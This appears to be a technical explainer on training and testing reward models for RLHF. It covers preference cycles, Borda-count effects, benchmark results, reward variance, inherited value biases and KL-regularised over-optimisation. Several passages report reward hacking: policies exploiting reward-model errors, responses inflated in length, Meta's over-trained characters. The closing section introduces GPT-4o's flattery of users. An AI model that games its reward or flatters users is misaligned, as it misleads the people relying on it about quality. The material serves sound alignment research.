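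*On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) adapts both models to direct preference optimization, which trains the policy on pairs without a separate reward model. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) reports that modelling ties helps but calls for more human-labelled data that includes them. A developer whose raters already mark ties, as OpenAI's did, could try either model without collecting new data.

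**Regression on ratings.** If raters give each response a number, the model can learn to predict it by minimising the squared error. Unlike pairs, ratings provide a scale that applies across prompts. But people use rating scales inconsistently, as the repeated ratings in PRISM showed. *Pragma-VL* (2026) gives pairs and ratings equal weight in training a reward model for a system that handles images and text. The pairs teach the model which response is better, and separate ratings for helpfulness and harmlessness set the absolute level of each score.

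A pairwise model takes the prompt and both responses as one input and outputs the probability that the first is better. It can compare the responses directly, for example by detecting that they give different dates. But it can't score a response alone, and finding the best of 16 responses by comparing every pair takes 120 evaluations, whereas a scalar model needs 16. It may also learn to favour the first or second position, so Nie and colleagues randomly varied which position held the better response during training. They trained a scalar model and a pairwise model on the same preference data, used the scalar model for reinforcement learning, and used both to evaluate the resulting policies. The pairwise model provides a second check on policies that may have learned to exploit the scalar model's flaws.

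### Preferences that no score can fit

A scalar score requires preferences to be strictly consistent. If A scores 0.99 higher than B and B scores 0.99 higher than C, then A must score 1.98 higher than C, so the model predicts that 88% of raters will prefer A to C. Real raters might split 75 to 25 on A versus C, and then no set of scores fits all three comparisons.

Cycles are the extreme case. *Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning* (2026) gives an example with three raters:

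- The first ranks the responses A, B, C.
- The second ranks them B, C, A.
- The third ranks them C, A, B.

Each rater is perfectly consistent. Yet two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. To match a two-to-one majority, a Bradley–Terry gap has to be ln 2, or 0.69. The three requirements are

r_A − r_B = 0.69, r_B − r_C = 0.69, r_C − r_A = 0.69.

The left-hand sides add up to zero whatever the scores are, but the right-hand sides add up to 2.08, so no scores can satisfy all three equations. The best fit gives all three responses the same score and predicts an even split on every pair, while a model free to treat each pair separately could be right two times out of three. Replacing the logistic function doesn't help. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) gives the general condition. Once the preference probabilities are converted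 into gaps, a scalar reward can fit them only if the gaps around every cycle sum to zero.

One person's preferences can form a cycle too. *Reinforcement Learning with Pairwise Preferences in Long-Term Decision Problems* (2026) cites the mathematician Kenneth May's 1954 observation that preferences based on several features are often intransitive. For example, a rater might judge accuracy, brevity and tone, and prefer whichever response wins on two of the three. If the responses rank A, B, C on accuracy, B, C, A on brevity, and C, A, B on tone, the rater will prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A.

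A pairwise model can represent such a cycle because it doesn't have to derive its preference from two separate scores. The General Preference Model, which *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses as its source of reward, can also represent cycles, but it processes each response separately. It gives each response a list of numbers instead of a single score, and combines two lists so that swapping the responses reverses the sign of the result. In the simplest version, each response is a point on a circle, and the preference depends on the sine of the angle from one point to the other. Three responses spaced 120 degrees apart then form a cycle, with each preferred to the next. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) adds such a term to the ordinary Bradley–Terry score difference, so that the scores can capture overall quality and the added term can capture cycles.

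These models predict cyclic choices better in principle, but they don't determine which response to train the policy towards. If most raters prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, there is no best response.

### What the fit returns when raters want different things

Cycles are only one result of pooling comparisons from people who disagree. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, study the general case, which they call hidden context. This is anything that affects a rater's choice but isn't part of the reward model's input, such as the rater's identity or the instruction the rater was following.

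The Bradley–Terry fit provably ranks responses by their Borda count, a quantity from voting theory, if data is unlimited, every pair is compared equally often, and the model is flexible enough to give any response any score. A response's Borda count is its average chance of beating the other responses. The gradient with respect to a response's score is zero only when the wins the model predicts for it, summed over all its opponents, equal the wins it actually gets. A response with more wins therefore ends up with a higher score.

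The fitted scores can contradict the majority's preference between two responses. Suppose 55% of raters rank three responses A, B, C, another 40% rank them B, C, A, and the remaining 5% rank them C, A, B. Then 60% of raters prefer A to B and 55% prefer A to C, so A's average win rate is 57.5%. B wins only 40% of the time against A but 95% against C, so its average is 67.5%. Fitting Bradley–Terry scores to these figures gives about 1.25 for B, 0.96 for A and 0 for C. The model therefore predicts that 57% of raters will choose B over A, when only 40% do. Without C in the data, A would have scored higher than B.

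Under Borda count, raters can also gain by answering tactically. If the 55% who favour A still ranked it first but pretended to prefer C to B, B's average would fall to 40% and A would have the highest score. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that this gives raters who want to influence a model a reason to misreport their preferences.

A second problem is that comparisons don't record how much a choice matters to the person making it. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine an assistant that helps American students apply to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a federal programme for low-income students, but the few who need the grant need it badly. Suppose 80% of users lose 1 point of benefit when the assistant mentions the grant and 20% gain 20. The average gain from mentioning it is 3.2 points. But 80% of the comparisons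 favour leaving it out, so the reward model scores the response without the grant 1.39 higher. Regression on honest ratings would have given the higher score to the response that mentions it.

The paper shows that Borda count in effect replaces each person's benefit from a response with its percentile among all the responses that person might see, which shrinks extreme values. This can be a safeguard as well as a loss of information, since regression gives the most influence to whoever reports the most extreme feelings. When disagreement is only random noise that affects all responses alike, the fitted scores rank responses by average benefit. In general, though, no method can recover average benefit from comparisons alone, however many it has.

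### Remedies for pooled preferences

Distributional preference learning, the remedy that Siththaranjan and colleagues propose, has the reward model output a range of possible scores for each response. One version outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation s, and its loss for a pair in which a rater prefers A to B is

−log Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Another version gives a probability to each of several fixed score levels. In both, a wide range marks a response that different raters, or raters with different instructions, would judge differently.

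The researchers tested this on Anthropic's data, where half the labels record which response was more helpful and the other half record which was more harmless. A reward model trained on the mixture has no information about which criterion a label reflects. They then had each reward model score pairs of responses to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a model into giving harmful help, and counted how often it scored the harmful response higher.

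| Reward model | Labels | Prefers harmful response | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single score | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Single score | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Single score | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and deviation | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and deviation, cautious | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Score levels | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Score levels, cautious | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

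The "cautious" rows use the bottom 1% of each response's range as its score, so a response rated highly for helpfulness and badly for harm gets a low score. Without this rule, both versions that output a range gave the harmful response the higher score more often than the ordinary model did. With it, the score-level version did so about half as often as the ordinary model, but lost two percentage points of accuracy on helpfulness. The experiment compared scores on prepared responses and didn't train a policy, which might find new responses that score well even at the bottom of the range.

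The method can also help diagnose problems in preference data. The researchers calculated how much of the variation in scores the response explained. For the mean-and-deviation version, the share was 0.89 on the helpfulness labels, 0.77 on the harmlessness labels and 0.53 on the two combined. A developer who sees a similar drop after merging two datasets might reasonably suspect that the raters for each dataset judged responses by different criteria.

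Separate reward models are simpler when the developer already knows what divides the labels. For Llama 2, Meta trained one model for helpfulness and another for safety. On Meta's helpfulness test, the helpfulness model was right 63.2% of the time and the safety model 56.2%. On the safety test, the safety model was right 64.5% of the time and the helpfulness model 62.8%. During reinforcement learning, Meta based the reward on the safety score if it had tagged the prompt as risky or the score fell below a threshold, and on the helpfulness score otherwise. A single network can also output several scores. *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (Zhong, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes one with an extra layer that sets the weight of each objective for a given task.

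If the division is between people, the developer can fit a separate Bradley–Terry model for each person, as in *To Go Far, Go Together* (2026). This needs enough comparisons from every user and a record of who made them. If one policy has to serve everyone, the developer also has to decide how to combine the scores. Fitting one model to the pooled comparisons also combines people's preferences, by Borda count, though the developer usually hasn't chosen that rule.

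## Testing a reward model before training against it

Developers test a reward model before training against it because reinforcement learning repeats the model's mistakes across a huge number of responses, and a failed run is expensive. The simplest test uses comparisons that they kept out of the reward model's training data.

### Held-out accuracy and calibration

Held-out accuracy is the share of held-out preference pairs in which the reward model gives the chosen response the higher score. Disagreement between raters limits this accuracy, so 70% may be close to the best possible result on one dataset and poor on another.

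Calibration measures how well the size of the score gap predicts raters' choices. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a gap of 1 predicts that 73% of raters will choose the higher-scoring response. Developers can check this by grouping held-out pairs with similar gaps and counting how often raters chose the higher-scoring response. If they did so in only 60% of pairs with a gap near 1, the model is overconfident. Accuracy can't detect this, because doubling every score raises a 73% prediction to 88% without changing any ranking. Dividing all scores by a constant fitted to the held-out pairs often corrects the overconfidence.

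Both tests miss errors that the training and test data share. If raters favour responses with broken web links, as Anthropic's did, a reward model that learns the same preference is marked correct for it on the held-out pairs. As training goes on, the policy's responses also become less like those in the pairs. And a reward model with a good average score can still do badly on a particular subject.

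### RewardBench 2

Public benchmarks let developers compare reward models on prompts from outside their own data. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,865 prompts in six domains. About 70% came from people's real conversations with chatbots and had not appeared in earlier benchmarks. In every domain except Ties, each prompt has one right response and three wrong ones. The reward model passes if it scores the right one highest, so guessing would succeed 25% of the time.

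The table shows the two best results from June 2025. Gemini 2.5 Flash is a general language model that the researchers prompted to act as a judge, while QRM-Gemma-2-27B is a trained reward model.

| Domain | Prompts | The right response | Gemini 2.5 Flash | QRM-Gemma-2-27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | Contains no factual errors | 65.7 | 78.5 |
| Precise instruction-following | 160 | Obeys a constraint, such as avoiding the letter "u" | 55.3 | 37.2 |
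| Mathematics | 183 | Reaches the correct answer | 81.1 | 69.9 |
| Safety | 450 | Declines all or part of an unsuitable request | 90.9 | 95.8 |
| Focus | 495 | Answers the question that the user asked | 86.7 | 95.4 |
| Ties | 102 | Is one of several correct answers | 83.4 | 83.2 |
| Average | 1,865 | | 77.2 | 76.7 |

The average gives each domain equal weight, so a Ties prompt counts about five times as much as a Focus prompt. The safety score can mislead because every safety item compares one response that rightly declines with three that comply. A reward model that always preferred refusals would therefore get a perfect score.

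Ties prompts have many correct answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". Part of the score depends on whether every correct answer outscores every wrong one. The rest depends on whether the gap between correct and wrong answers is larger than the spread among the correct ones. Suppose a reward model gives "red" 2.0, "green" 1.6 and "brown" 0.5. The correct answers are 0.4 apart and the lower one is 1.1 above "brown", so the model passes both parts. If "red" scored 3.0 and "green" 1.0, the ranking would still be right, but the model would fail the second part. In training, it would push the policy towards "red" even though "green" is equally correct.

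Leading models scored about 20 points lower than on the first RewardBench, which used pairs of responses. Some of that drop would occur even with equally hard prompts, because the right response must now outrank three wrong ones. A model that ranks the right response above any one wrong response 90% of the time ranks it above all three only 73% of the time if its errors are independent.

Published scores have since reached at least 84.1%, which *Skill-RM* (2026) lists for Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, an 8-billion-parameter reward model. Results still vary widely by domain. *Support Vector Rubrics* (2026) reports that a judge model with learned rubrics scored 81.9% on precise instruction-following, against 64.1% for a Skywork model, but 72.4% on safety, against the Skywork model's 96.7%. Judge models' scores also depend heavily on their prompts. In *Beyond Rubrics* (2026), better evaluation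 instructions raised RewardBench 2 scores by more than 10%. Stanford AIMS Lab's *RewardBench 2* page covers 188 models and does not class the benchmark as saturated.

### When a high score may reflect the test data

Anyone can download these benchmarks, so their contents can end up in a reward model's training data, deliberately or not. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) reports that Skywork removed 4,957 pairs from an earlier dataset because they overlapped with prompts in the first RewardBench.

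*Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) introduced a new series of models trained on far more data, which people and AI had curated together. Zhilin Wang found the results suspiciously good in *Open-Data Reward Model Evaluations are Dead* (2025). The strongest version, trained on 40 million pairs, beat earlier models on every benchmark, including some whose results normally correlate only weakly. Skywork had not released the data or shown that the model improved a policy.

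Wang devised an indirect test using 154 questions from another benchmark, JudgeBench. Its prompts tell the model to finish by repeating the answer letter five times, as in "KKKKK". This instruction doesn't affect which answer is right, so Wang removed it from the prompts and the repeated letters from the responses. Accuracy fell from 80.5% to 66.9% for the 40-million-pair model, or about 21 fewer questions correct. Four other Skywork models each got 7 to 9 fewer correct.

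This is good evidence that the strongest version had overfitted to JudgeBench's format, but not that Skywork had trained on the test itself. It also doesn't discredit the 84.1% on RewardBench 2, because a different version, trained on less data, got that score and lost only 4.6 points in Wang's test. Developers can test any benchmark the same way by changing an irrelevant detail and checking whether the score changes. Wang also suggests keeping some test data private.

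### How well benchmark scores predict results

Malik and colleagues tested whether scores on their benchmark, RewardBench 2, predict how useful a reward model will be. For best-of-N sampling, an 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model wrote 16 responses to each prompt from seven existing tests of mathematics, coding, factual recall and other skills. Each of 113 reward models then picked its highest-scoring response. The reward models' average RewardBench 2 scores had a linear correlation of 0.87 with the quality of the responses they picked.

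RewardBench 2 scores predicted the results of reinforcement learning much less well. The researchers used PPO to train the same Tülu model against each of 17 reward models separately. Before this training, the model averaged 54.1 on nine tests. Very weak reward models produced weaker policies, but those with RewardBench 2 scores from 49.8 to 68.5 all raised the average to about 60.

Some reward models with even higher benchmark scores did much worse when used to train the Tülu policy, often failing to improve it at all. Lowering the KL penalty did not close the gap. These reward models had started from Meta's Llama 3.1 Instruct instead of a Tülu model, which gave them an advantage on the benchmark. With the same preference data, the best reward model built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct averaged 72.8%, compared with 68.2% when starting from Tülu's supervised model and 64.9% from the plain pretrained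 Llama. OpenAI found a smaller effect when it compared starting points for InstructGPT.

The Tülu and Llama Instruct models both start from the pretrained Llama 3.1 8B and differ only in their later training, so the experiment shows that a mismatch can matter even within one model family. The researchers didn't test more distant combinations, such as a Gemma reward model with a Llama policy, because they used only reward models that split text into tokens the same way as the policy.

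Results also fell when the reward model was trained on different prompts from those used in PPO. The cause of the same-family effect is less clear. Malik and colleagues found that reward models slightly favour text from their own base model when ranking eight models' responses to 977 prompts, but they did not show that this preference explains the poor PPO results. They advise copying the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model and applying it to one's own base model, instead of downloading the finished reward model.

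Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, had people judge the trained policies. Their benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations, has two parts. One contains 16,038 human votes comparing responses from 20 chatbots, taken from Chatbot Arena, where people compare two anonymous chatbots. The other contains 2,555 prompts with checkable answers and 32 responses to each, all from the same model, so a reward model has to tell right answers from wrong ones written in a similar style.

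To find out which measurements predict the results of training, the researchers chose nine popular reward models. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts, and each reward model scored them all. For each reward model, the researchers paired the top-scoring response to every prompt with another chosen at random. They then trained nine copies of the Llama model by direct preference optimization, one on each reward model's pairs. On Chatbot Arena, users cast 12,190 votes on the trained models without knowing which ones they were comparing.

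The best of the nine earned an Arena rating of 1216, compared with 1178 for the original Llama model. Four had ratings between 1172 and 1176, so their reward models had brought no measurable benefit. Three of the nine reward models also appear in RewardBench 2's results from June 2025, and the order is exactly reversed:

| Reward model | RewardBench 2 | Arena rating of the trained policy |
|---|---|---|
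| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 75.8 | 1173 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 73.1 | 1176 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 66.5 | 1189 |

Three models are too few to show that the benchmark misleads, but they illustrate the risk of choosing by rank.

Frick and colleagues found that scores on the first RewardBench correlated negatively with the Arena ratings, while scores on their own benchmark had a correlation of 0.77. Accuracy on the human votes predicted the ratings better than any other measure, including how confidently each reward model ranked the 20 chatbots. A reward model's results in its weakest categories tended to predict more than its average did, perhaps because a policy can exploit any weak area during training. This is a reason for developers to check a reward model's worst domain before its average.

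The figure of 0.77 is uncertain. With nine models, the usual 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.2 to 0.95, and the researchers had many combinations of metric and category to choose from. Direct preference optimization learns from a fixed set of responses, so the policy has less chance to find new flaws in the reward model than it would under PPO. This experiment gives better evidence than RewardBench 2's about what people like, but weaker evidence about reinforcement learning.

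### Accurate reward models that teach slowly

Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, but reinforcement learning also depends on the distances between them. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) measure how spread out the scores are using reward variance. For one prompt, this is the average squared difference between a response's score and the mean score, over responses sampled from the current policy. If those responses all get nearly the same score, the variance is close to zero and the policy has little to learn from.

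Suppose a policy gives three possible responses to the career prompt, each with probability one third. Two reward models score them as follows:

| Response | True quality | Flat model | Spread model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: five concrete ideas | 1.0 | 0.52 | 0.9 |
| B: five vague ideas | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.1 |
| C: off-topic advice | 0.0 | 0.48 | 0.2 |

The flat model ranks all three pairs correctly, and its reward variance is 0.0003. The spread model ranks B and C in the wrong order, so its accuracy is only 67%, but its reward variance is 0.13.

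In a simple form of reinforcement learning, each response's probability is proportional to e raised to an adjustable number called a logit. One training step changes the logit by the response's probability times the difference between its score and the average score. With the flat model, A's logit rises by 1/3 × 0.02, or 0.007, and its probability rises from 33.3% to 33.6%. With the spread model, the logit rises by 1/3 × 0.5, or 0.17, and the probability reaches 39.1%. Average true quality rises about 18 times as much with the spread model, even though it is less accurate.

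Razin and colleagues prove a general version of this. However accurate the reward model is, the time needed to raise the average reward by a set amount is at least proportional to 1 divided by the cube root of the variance. Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 therefore raises this minimum time tenfold.

Multiplying all the scores by a large number would fix the toy example, but real training estimates each step from a small sample of responses. When the scores are nearly equal, noise can dominate the estimate, and multiplying the scores amplifies the noise too. Rescaling did not change the trends in the researchers' preliminary experiments. Best-of-N sampling doesn't have this problem because it uses only the order of the scores. A perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice for it.

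The researchers tested the theory on a policy with 2.8 billion parameters, using ArmoRM, an existing reward model, in place of human preferences. They trained five reward models on ArmoRM's labels, varying the share of pairs written by the policy, and made a sixth by squeezing ArmoRM's scores closer together without changing their order. All the models' scores were on a common scale. The table shows three of the first five models, the sixth, and ArmoRM.

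| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on other models' responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| All training pairs from the policy | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Half from the policy | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| None from the policy | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| ArmoRM, squeezed | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| ArmoRM | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

The squeezed model improved the policy much more slowly than less accurate ones did. For the first couple of epochs, training against one of the imperfect models raised ArmoRM's score faster than training against ArmoRM itself. The advantage didn't last, because progress against imperfect models levelled off sooner and sometimes reversed with longer training. Choosing by an ordinary benchmark would also have meant picking the wrong model from the first three rows. The one trained on none of the policy's responses is the most accurate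 on other models' text, but such models were poor at improving the policy and tended to encourage over-optimisation.

Variance alone isn't enough either. In a second experiment with four public reward models, the least accurate produced the highest variance for every policy. Training against it raised the score it gave the most, but true quality did not rise to match. The best reward model also differed between policies. The average of variance and accuracy predicted early gains better than either alone, with a correlation of 0.94 in the first experiment.

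Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* that some reward model errors matter more than others. A wrong score on a response that the policy almost never writes has little effect. Scoring a mediocre response too low can even help. In one simulation, the best response had a reward of 1, a mediocre but more likely one had 0.8, and the rest had −1. The policy settled on the mediocre response for a long time. When the researchers lowered the mediocre response's reward to −1, the policy moved straight to the best one.

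They turned this into a new accuracy measure, which ignores a ranking mistake if all the worse responses score below the policy's current average. Across 13 reward models and four policies, it usually predicted the gains from reinforcement learning better than ordinary accuracy did, but the correlation stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. Another reward model stood in for human judgement in these experiments, so the figures don't directly measure what people would prefer. *Probing Preference Representations* (2025) instead tests whether a reward model's internal state captures six dimensions of preference, and reports that the results correlate strongly with the quality of the trained language models.

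A developer can measure reward variance without human labels by sampling several responses per prompt from the policy and scoring them. Measuring the reward model's accuracy on the policy's own responses requires some new comparisons, but these are a better guide to training than a larger set of comparisons between other models' responses.

### Values inherited from pretraining

A reward model can also reflect preferences that its raters never expressed. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, audited ten leading open reward models, some built on Meta's Llama and others on Google's Gemma. They had each model score every token in its vocabulary as a complete answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The results therefore don't depend on which responses a policy writes.

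The researchers used 54 versions of the questions, half of them asking about the worst thing instead. They then compared the ranks of words that psychologists had classified as agency words, which concern individual goals (such as "success" and "freedom"), or communion words, which concern relationships (such as "love" and "family"). On the positive questions, Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed on the negative questions. One developer had trained a Llama-based and a Gemma-based reward model on the same preference data. The Llama version gave its top scores to variants of "Freedom" and the Gemma version to variants of "Love".

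These differences are relative and moderate in size. Even Llama-based models had more communion words than agency words among their top ten tokens, with averages of 3.7 and 2.3. For Gemma-based models, the averages were 5 and 0.

The same split appeared in the probabilities that the Llama and Gemma language models assigned to these words, both before and after instruction training. To see whether preference data could remove this gap, Christian and colleagues trained pairs of reward models, one on Llama 3.2 3B and one on Gemma 2 2B, with identical data and settings. With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap narrowed during the first third of training, then stopped shrinking before it closed. They also trained on between 13,000 and 106,000 comparisons from another dataset. More data made the gap smaller, and roughly 100,000 comparisons were needed to largely remove it.

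That number doesn't apply to every model. Reward models built on Qwen, Alibaba's model family, still differed from both the Llama and Gemma ones after 100,000 comparisons. Two public reward models still differed greatly from each other after more than 630,000, possibly because their training method is designed to preserve the base model's ability to generate text. InstructGPT's 33,000 ranked prompts could yield up to about 1.2 million pairs, but pairs that share responses provide less information than the same number of independent comparisons.

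The audit mostly concerns one-word answers, and the researchers didn't train policies to test whether the difference also appears in longer responses. A developer can still use it to compare candidate base models on the values that matter for a product before paying for preference data. If two candidates give clearly different answers, the preference data should include prompts on which those values conflict, since raters' choices on unrelated prompts may not remove the difference.

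## Training against the reward model and detecting over-optimisation

A reward model that passes these tests still makes mistakes, and a policy trained against it tends to exploit them. How many it exploits depends partly on how close training keeps the policy to the initial model.

### The objective and its solution

For each prompt, training looks for the policy π that maximises

E[r(y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀).

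Here r(y) is the reward model's score for response y, E is the average over responses sampled from π, and π₀ is the policy before reinforcement learning, usually the supervised fine-tuned model. β sets how strongly the objective penalises moving away from π₀.

The KL divergence of the trained policy π from the starting policy π₀ is the average of log(π(y)/π₀(y)) over responses y sampled from π. PPO software therefore subtracts β log(π(y)/π₀(y)) from each response's score. If a response is ten times as likely under π as under π₀, its score drops by 2.3β.

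The objective has an exact solution. Putting both terms under one sum gives

Σ π(y) [r(y) − β log(π(y)/π₀(y))].

Because r(y) equals β log e^(r(y)/β), the bracket is the same as −β log(π(y) / (π₀(y) e^(r(y)/β))). The quantities π₀(y) e^(r(y)/β) don't add up to 1, but dividing each by their total, Z, turns them into a probability distribution:

π*(y) = π₀(y) e^(r(y)/β) / Z.

The objective then becomes β log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*). The first term doesn't depend on π. The KL divergence in the second term is never negative and is zero only when π and π* are identical. The best policy is therefore π*, the starting distribution with each response's probability multiplied by e^(r/β) and rescaled.

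Suppose π₀ produces the concrete answer to the career prompt 50% of the time and the vague answer the other 50%, and the concrete answer scores 1 point higher. With β = 0.5, the odds of the concrete answer rise by a factor of e², or about 7.4, so the best policy produces it 88% of the time. That share is 62% with β = 2 and above 99.99% with β = 0.1.

The Bradley–Terry loss leaves an additive constant in each prompt's scores undetermined, but this doesn't affect the optimal policy because the constant cancels in Z. Doubling all the scores does change the policy, in the same way as halving β, so a value of β from another project is a useful guide only if both reward models use the same scale.

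The formula also shows how much damage the same scoring error can do at different values of β. Suppose π₀ writes a bad response once in 1,000 attempts, and the reward model mistakenly scores it 2 points above all the others. The best policy then writes it 5% of the time with β = 0.5 and 96% of the time with β = 0.2.

### The KL cost of best-of-N

Best-of-N sampling has no β, but it also moves the distribution of responses. If the policy rarely repeats itself, the KL divergence between the selected responses and ordinary ones is

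log N − (N − 1)/N.

This follows from ranking all possible responses by score and letting u be a response's percentile, from 0 to 1. Ordinary responses are spread evenly over u, while the best of N has density N·u^(N−1), which is concentrated near 1. Averaging the logarithm of that density over the selected responses gives log N − (N − 1)/N, where the first term comes from the factor N and the second from the power of u.

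With natural logarithms, the KL divergence from the original policy is 0.64 for best-of-4, 1.84 for best-of-16 and 5.9 for best-of-1,000. It grows slowly because each doubling of N adds at most 0.69. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues note in *Helping or Herding?* (2023) that the formula is an upper bound. For a policy with only two equally likely responses, for example, the divergence can't exceed log 2, or 0.69, however many samples the system draws.

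### Measuring over-optimisation with a "gold" reward model

Tracking true quality throughout training would take a huge number of human labels, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a model's scores instead. They treated InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model as the truth and called it the gold reward model. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the higher-scoring response as preferred. They kept 10% of the pairs for testing and trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the rest. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

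The proxy's score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the researchers fitted two curves to the gold score:

- Best-of-N: d(α − βd)
- Reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d)

Both α and β are fitted constants, and this β is unrelated to the KL penalty. Roughly, α measures how fast true reward rises at first, and β measures how strongly over-optimisation lowers it. The researchers chose the best-of-N curve using data up to N = 1,000, and it predicted the results up to N = 60,000. The reinforcement learning curve fails near d = 0, where its slope is infinite.

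With illustrative values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, true reward under best-of-N peaks where α − 2βd = 0, at d = 2.5. This corresponds to a KL divergence of 6.25, or about best-of-1,400. The gain is 1.25 at the peak and 0.99 at best-of-16, so best-of-16 achieves 79% of the peak gain with about 1% of the samples. In this example, few developers would reach the decline by best-of-N alone.

Reinforcement learning can move the policy much further from its starting point than best-of-N can, because each step builds on the policy from the previous step. It also produced a far larger KL divergence than best-of-N for the same improvement, so KL divergence is a poor way to compare the two methods. When gold scores were plotted against proxy scores instead, the two methods looked more alike, and reinforcement learning reached a higher peak gold score.

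Larger proxies had smaller β, so optimisation against them did less harm. More data also helped, though proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. One pass through four times as much data worked much better than four passes through the smaller set. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less than the 1.2-billion-parameter one because it started from a higher score, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

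Random error alone doesn't explain the fall. Suppose a proxy's score is the true reward plus independent noise, both normally distributed with equal variance. Selecting for a high score then favours quality and luck equally, so the true reward still rises, but only half as much as the score. For the true reward to fall, the proxy has to be systematically wrong on unfamiliar responses. For example, Gao and colleagues suggest that if longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy may keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps.

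The experiment measures only the gap between a proxy and the labels it learned from. If human raters are fooled by responses that only look good, a gold model trained on their choices has the same flaw, and true quality peaks earlier than the curve shows.

### What later work confirms and changes

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) reproduced the general pattern of over-optimisation with open models. The pattern also appears in methods that train the policy directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the curve used for reinforcement learning also fits these methods when quality is judged by GPT-4, with half the typical error of a quadratic curve.

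Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the curves change with the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In their theory, the gain in true reward cannot exceed

σ √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where σ is the standard deviation of true reward across responses, K is the permitted KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons and p is the fraction of responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The bound comes from a simple selection problem. The best of n normally distributed candidates is about σ√(2 log n) above average, and M comparisons can involve at most 2M responses. Past a certain point, a larger KL budget brings no further gain because the data contain no more information. Doubling the number of comparisons justifies only about 0.69 more KL divergence.

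The theory assumes that a comparison gives no information about responses outside it, but real reward models generalise, so the experiments matter more than the proof. Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard and trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. They tested the proxies on 128 new prompts with 8,192 responses each. For the smallest proxy, the square root of log M explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold reward, compared with 57.1% for a straight line in M. Plain log M did almost as well, at 99.0%, and slightly better when the labels were noisy. The results clearly show steeply diminishing returns from more comparisons, but they only weakly favour the square root. The experiments also involved selecting or reweighting existing responses, not training a policy.

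Nie and colleagues trained version 12 of Meta's chat characters too hard against their reward model. On prompts from user traffic, the reward model preferred its responses to the previous version's 70.7% of the time, compared with 50–65% for successful versions. On prompts from internal testers, the figure was only 43.7%. In a week-long test, active users' engagement with the characters fell by 2.9%, although most other versions had raised it. The reward model's score had stopped predicting engagement, which isn't the same as quality but was what Meta wanted to increase.

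### Longer answers

Public reward models have many weaknesses that a policy could exploit. *HARVE* (2026) tested eight of them on pairs containing a sound response and a "hacked" one. The models' average rates of preferring the sound response ranged from 68% to 84%, and every model did poorly on at least one kind of hack. One model chose the sound response only 21% of the time when the hacked response had its expressions of doubt removed. Larger models were not always more robust, as a 20-billion-parameter model did worse than several smaller ones on most kinds of hack.

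The most familiar weakness of reward models is that they favour long responses. Singhal (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, found in three settings that reward rose during training largely because responses got longer. A reward for length alone reproduced most of RLHF's improvement over supervised fine-tuning. Much of the measured improvement may therefore have come from longer responses, which a developer could have requested in the prompt. The result also casts doubt on the evaluations, which evidently favoured long answers too. Singhal traced the problem mainly to reward models, which easily learn a preference for length from their training pairs.

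Over-optimisation distorts outputs differently depending on what the reward is meant to measure. In Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments, summaries became too wordy when the reward targeted overall quality and too short when it targeted factual accuracy. A shorter summary contains fewer claims that could be wrong.

### Flattery in GPT-4o

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it within days. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains what the company thinks went wrong.

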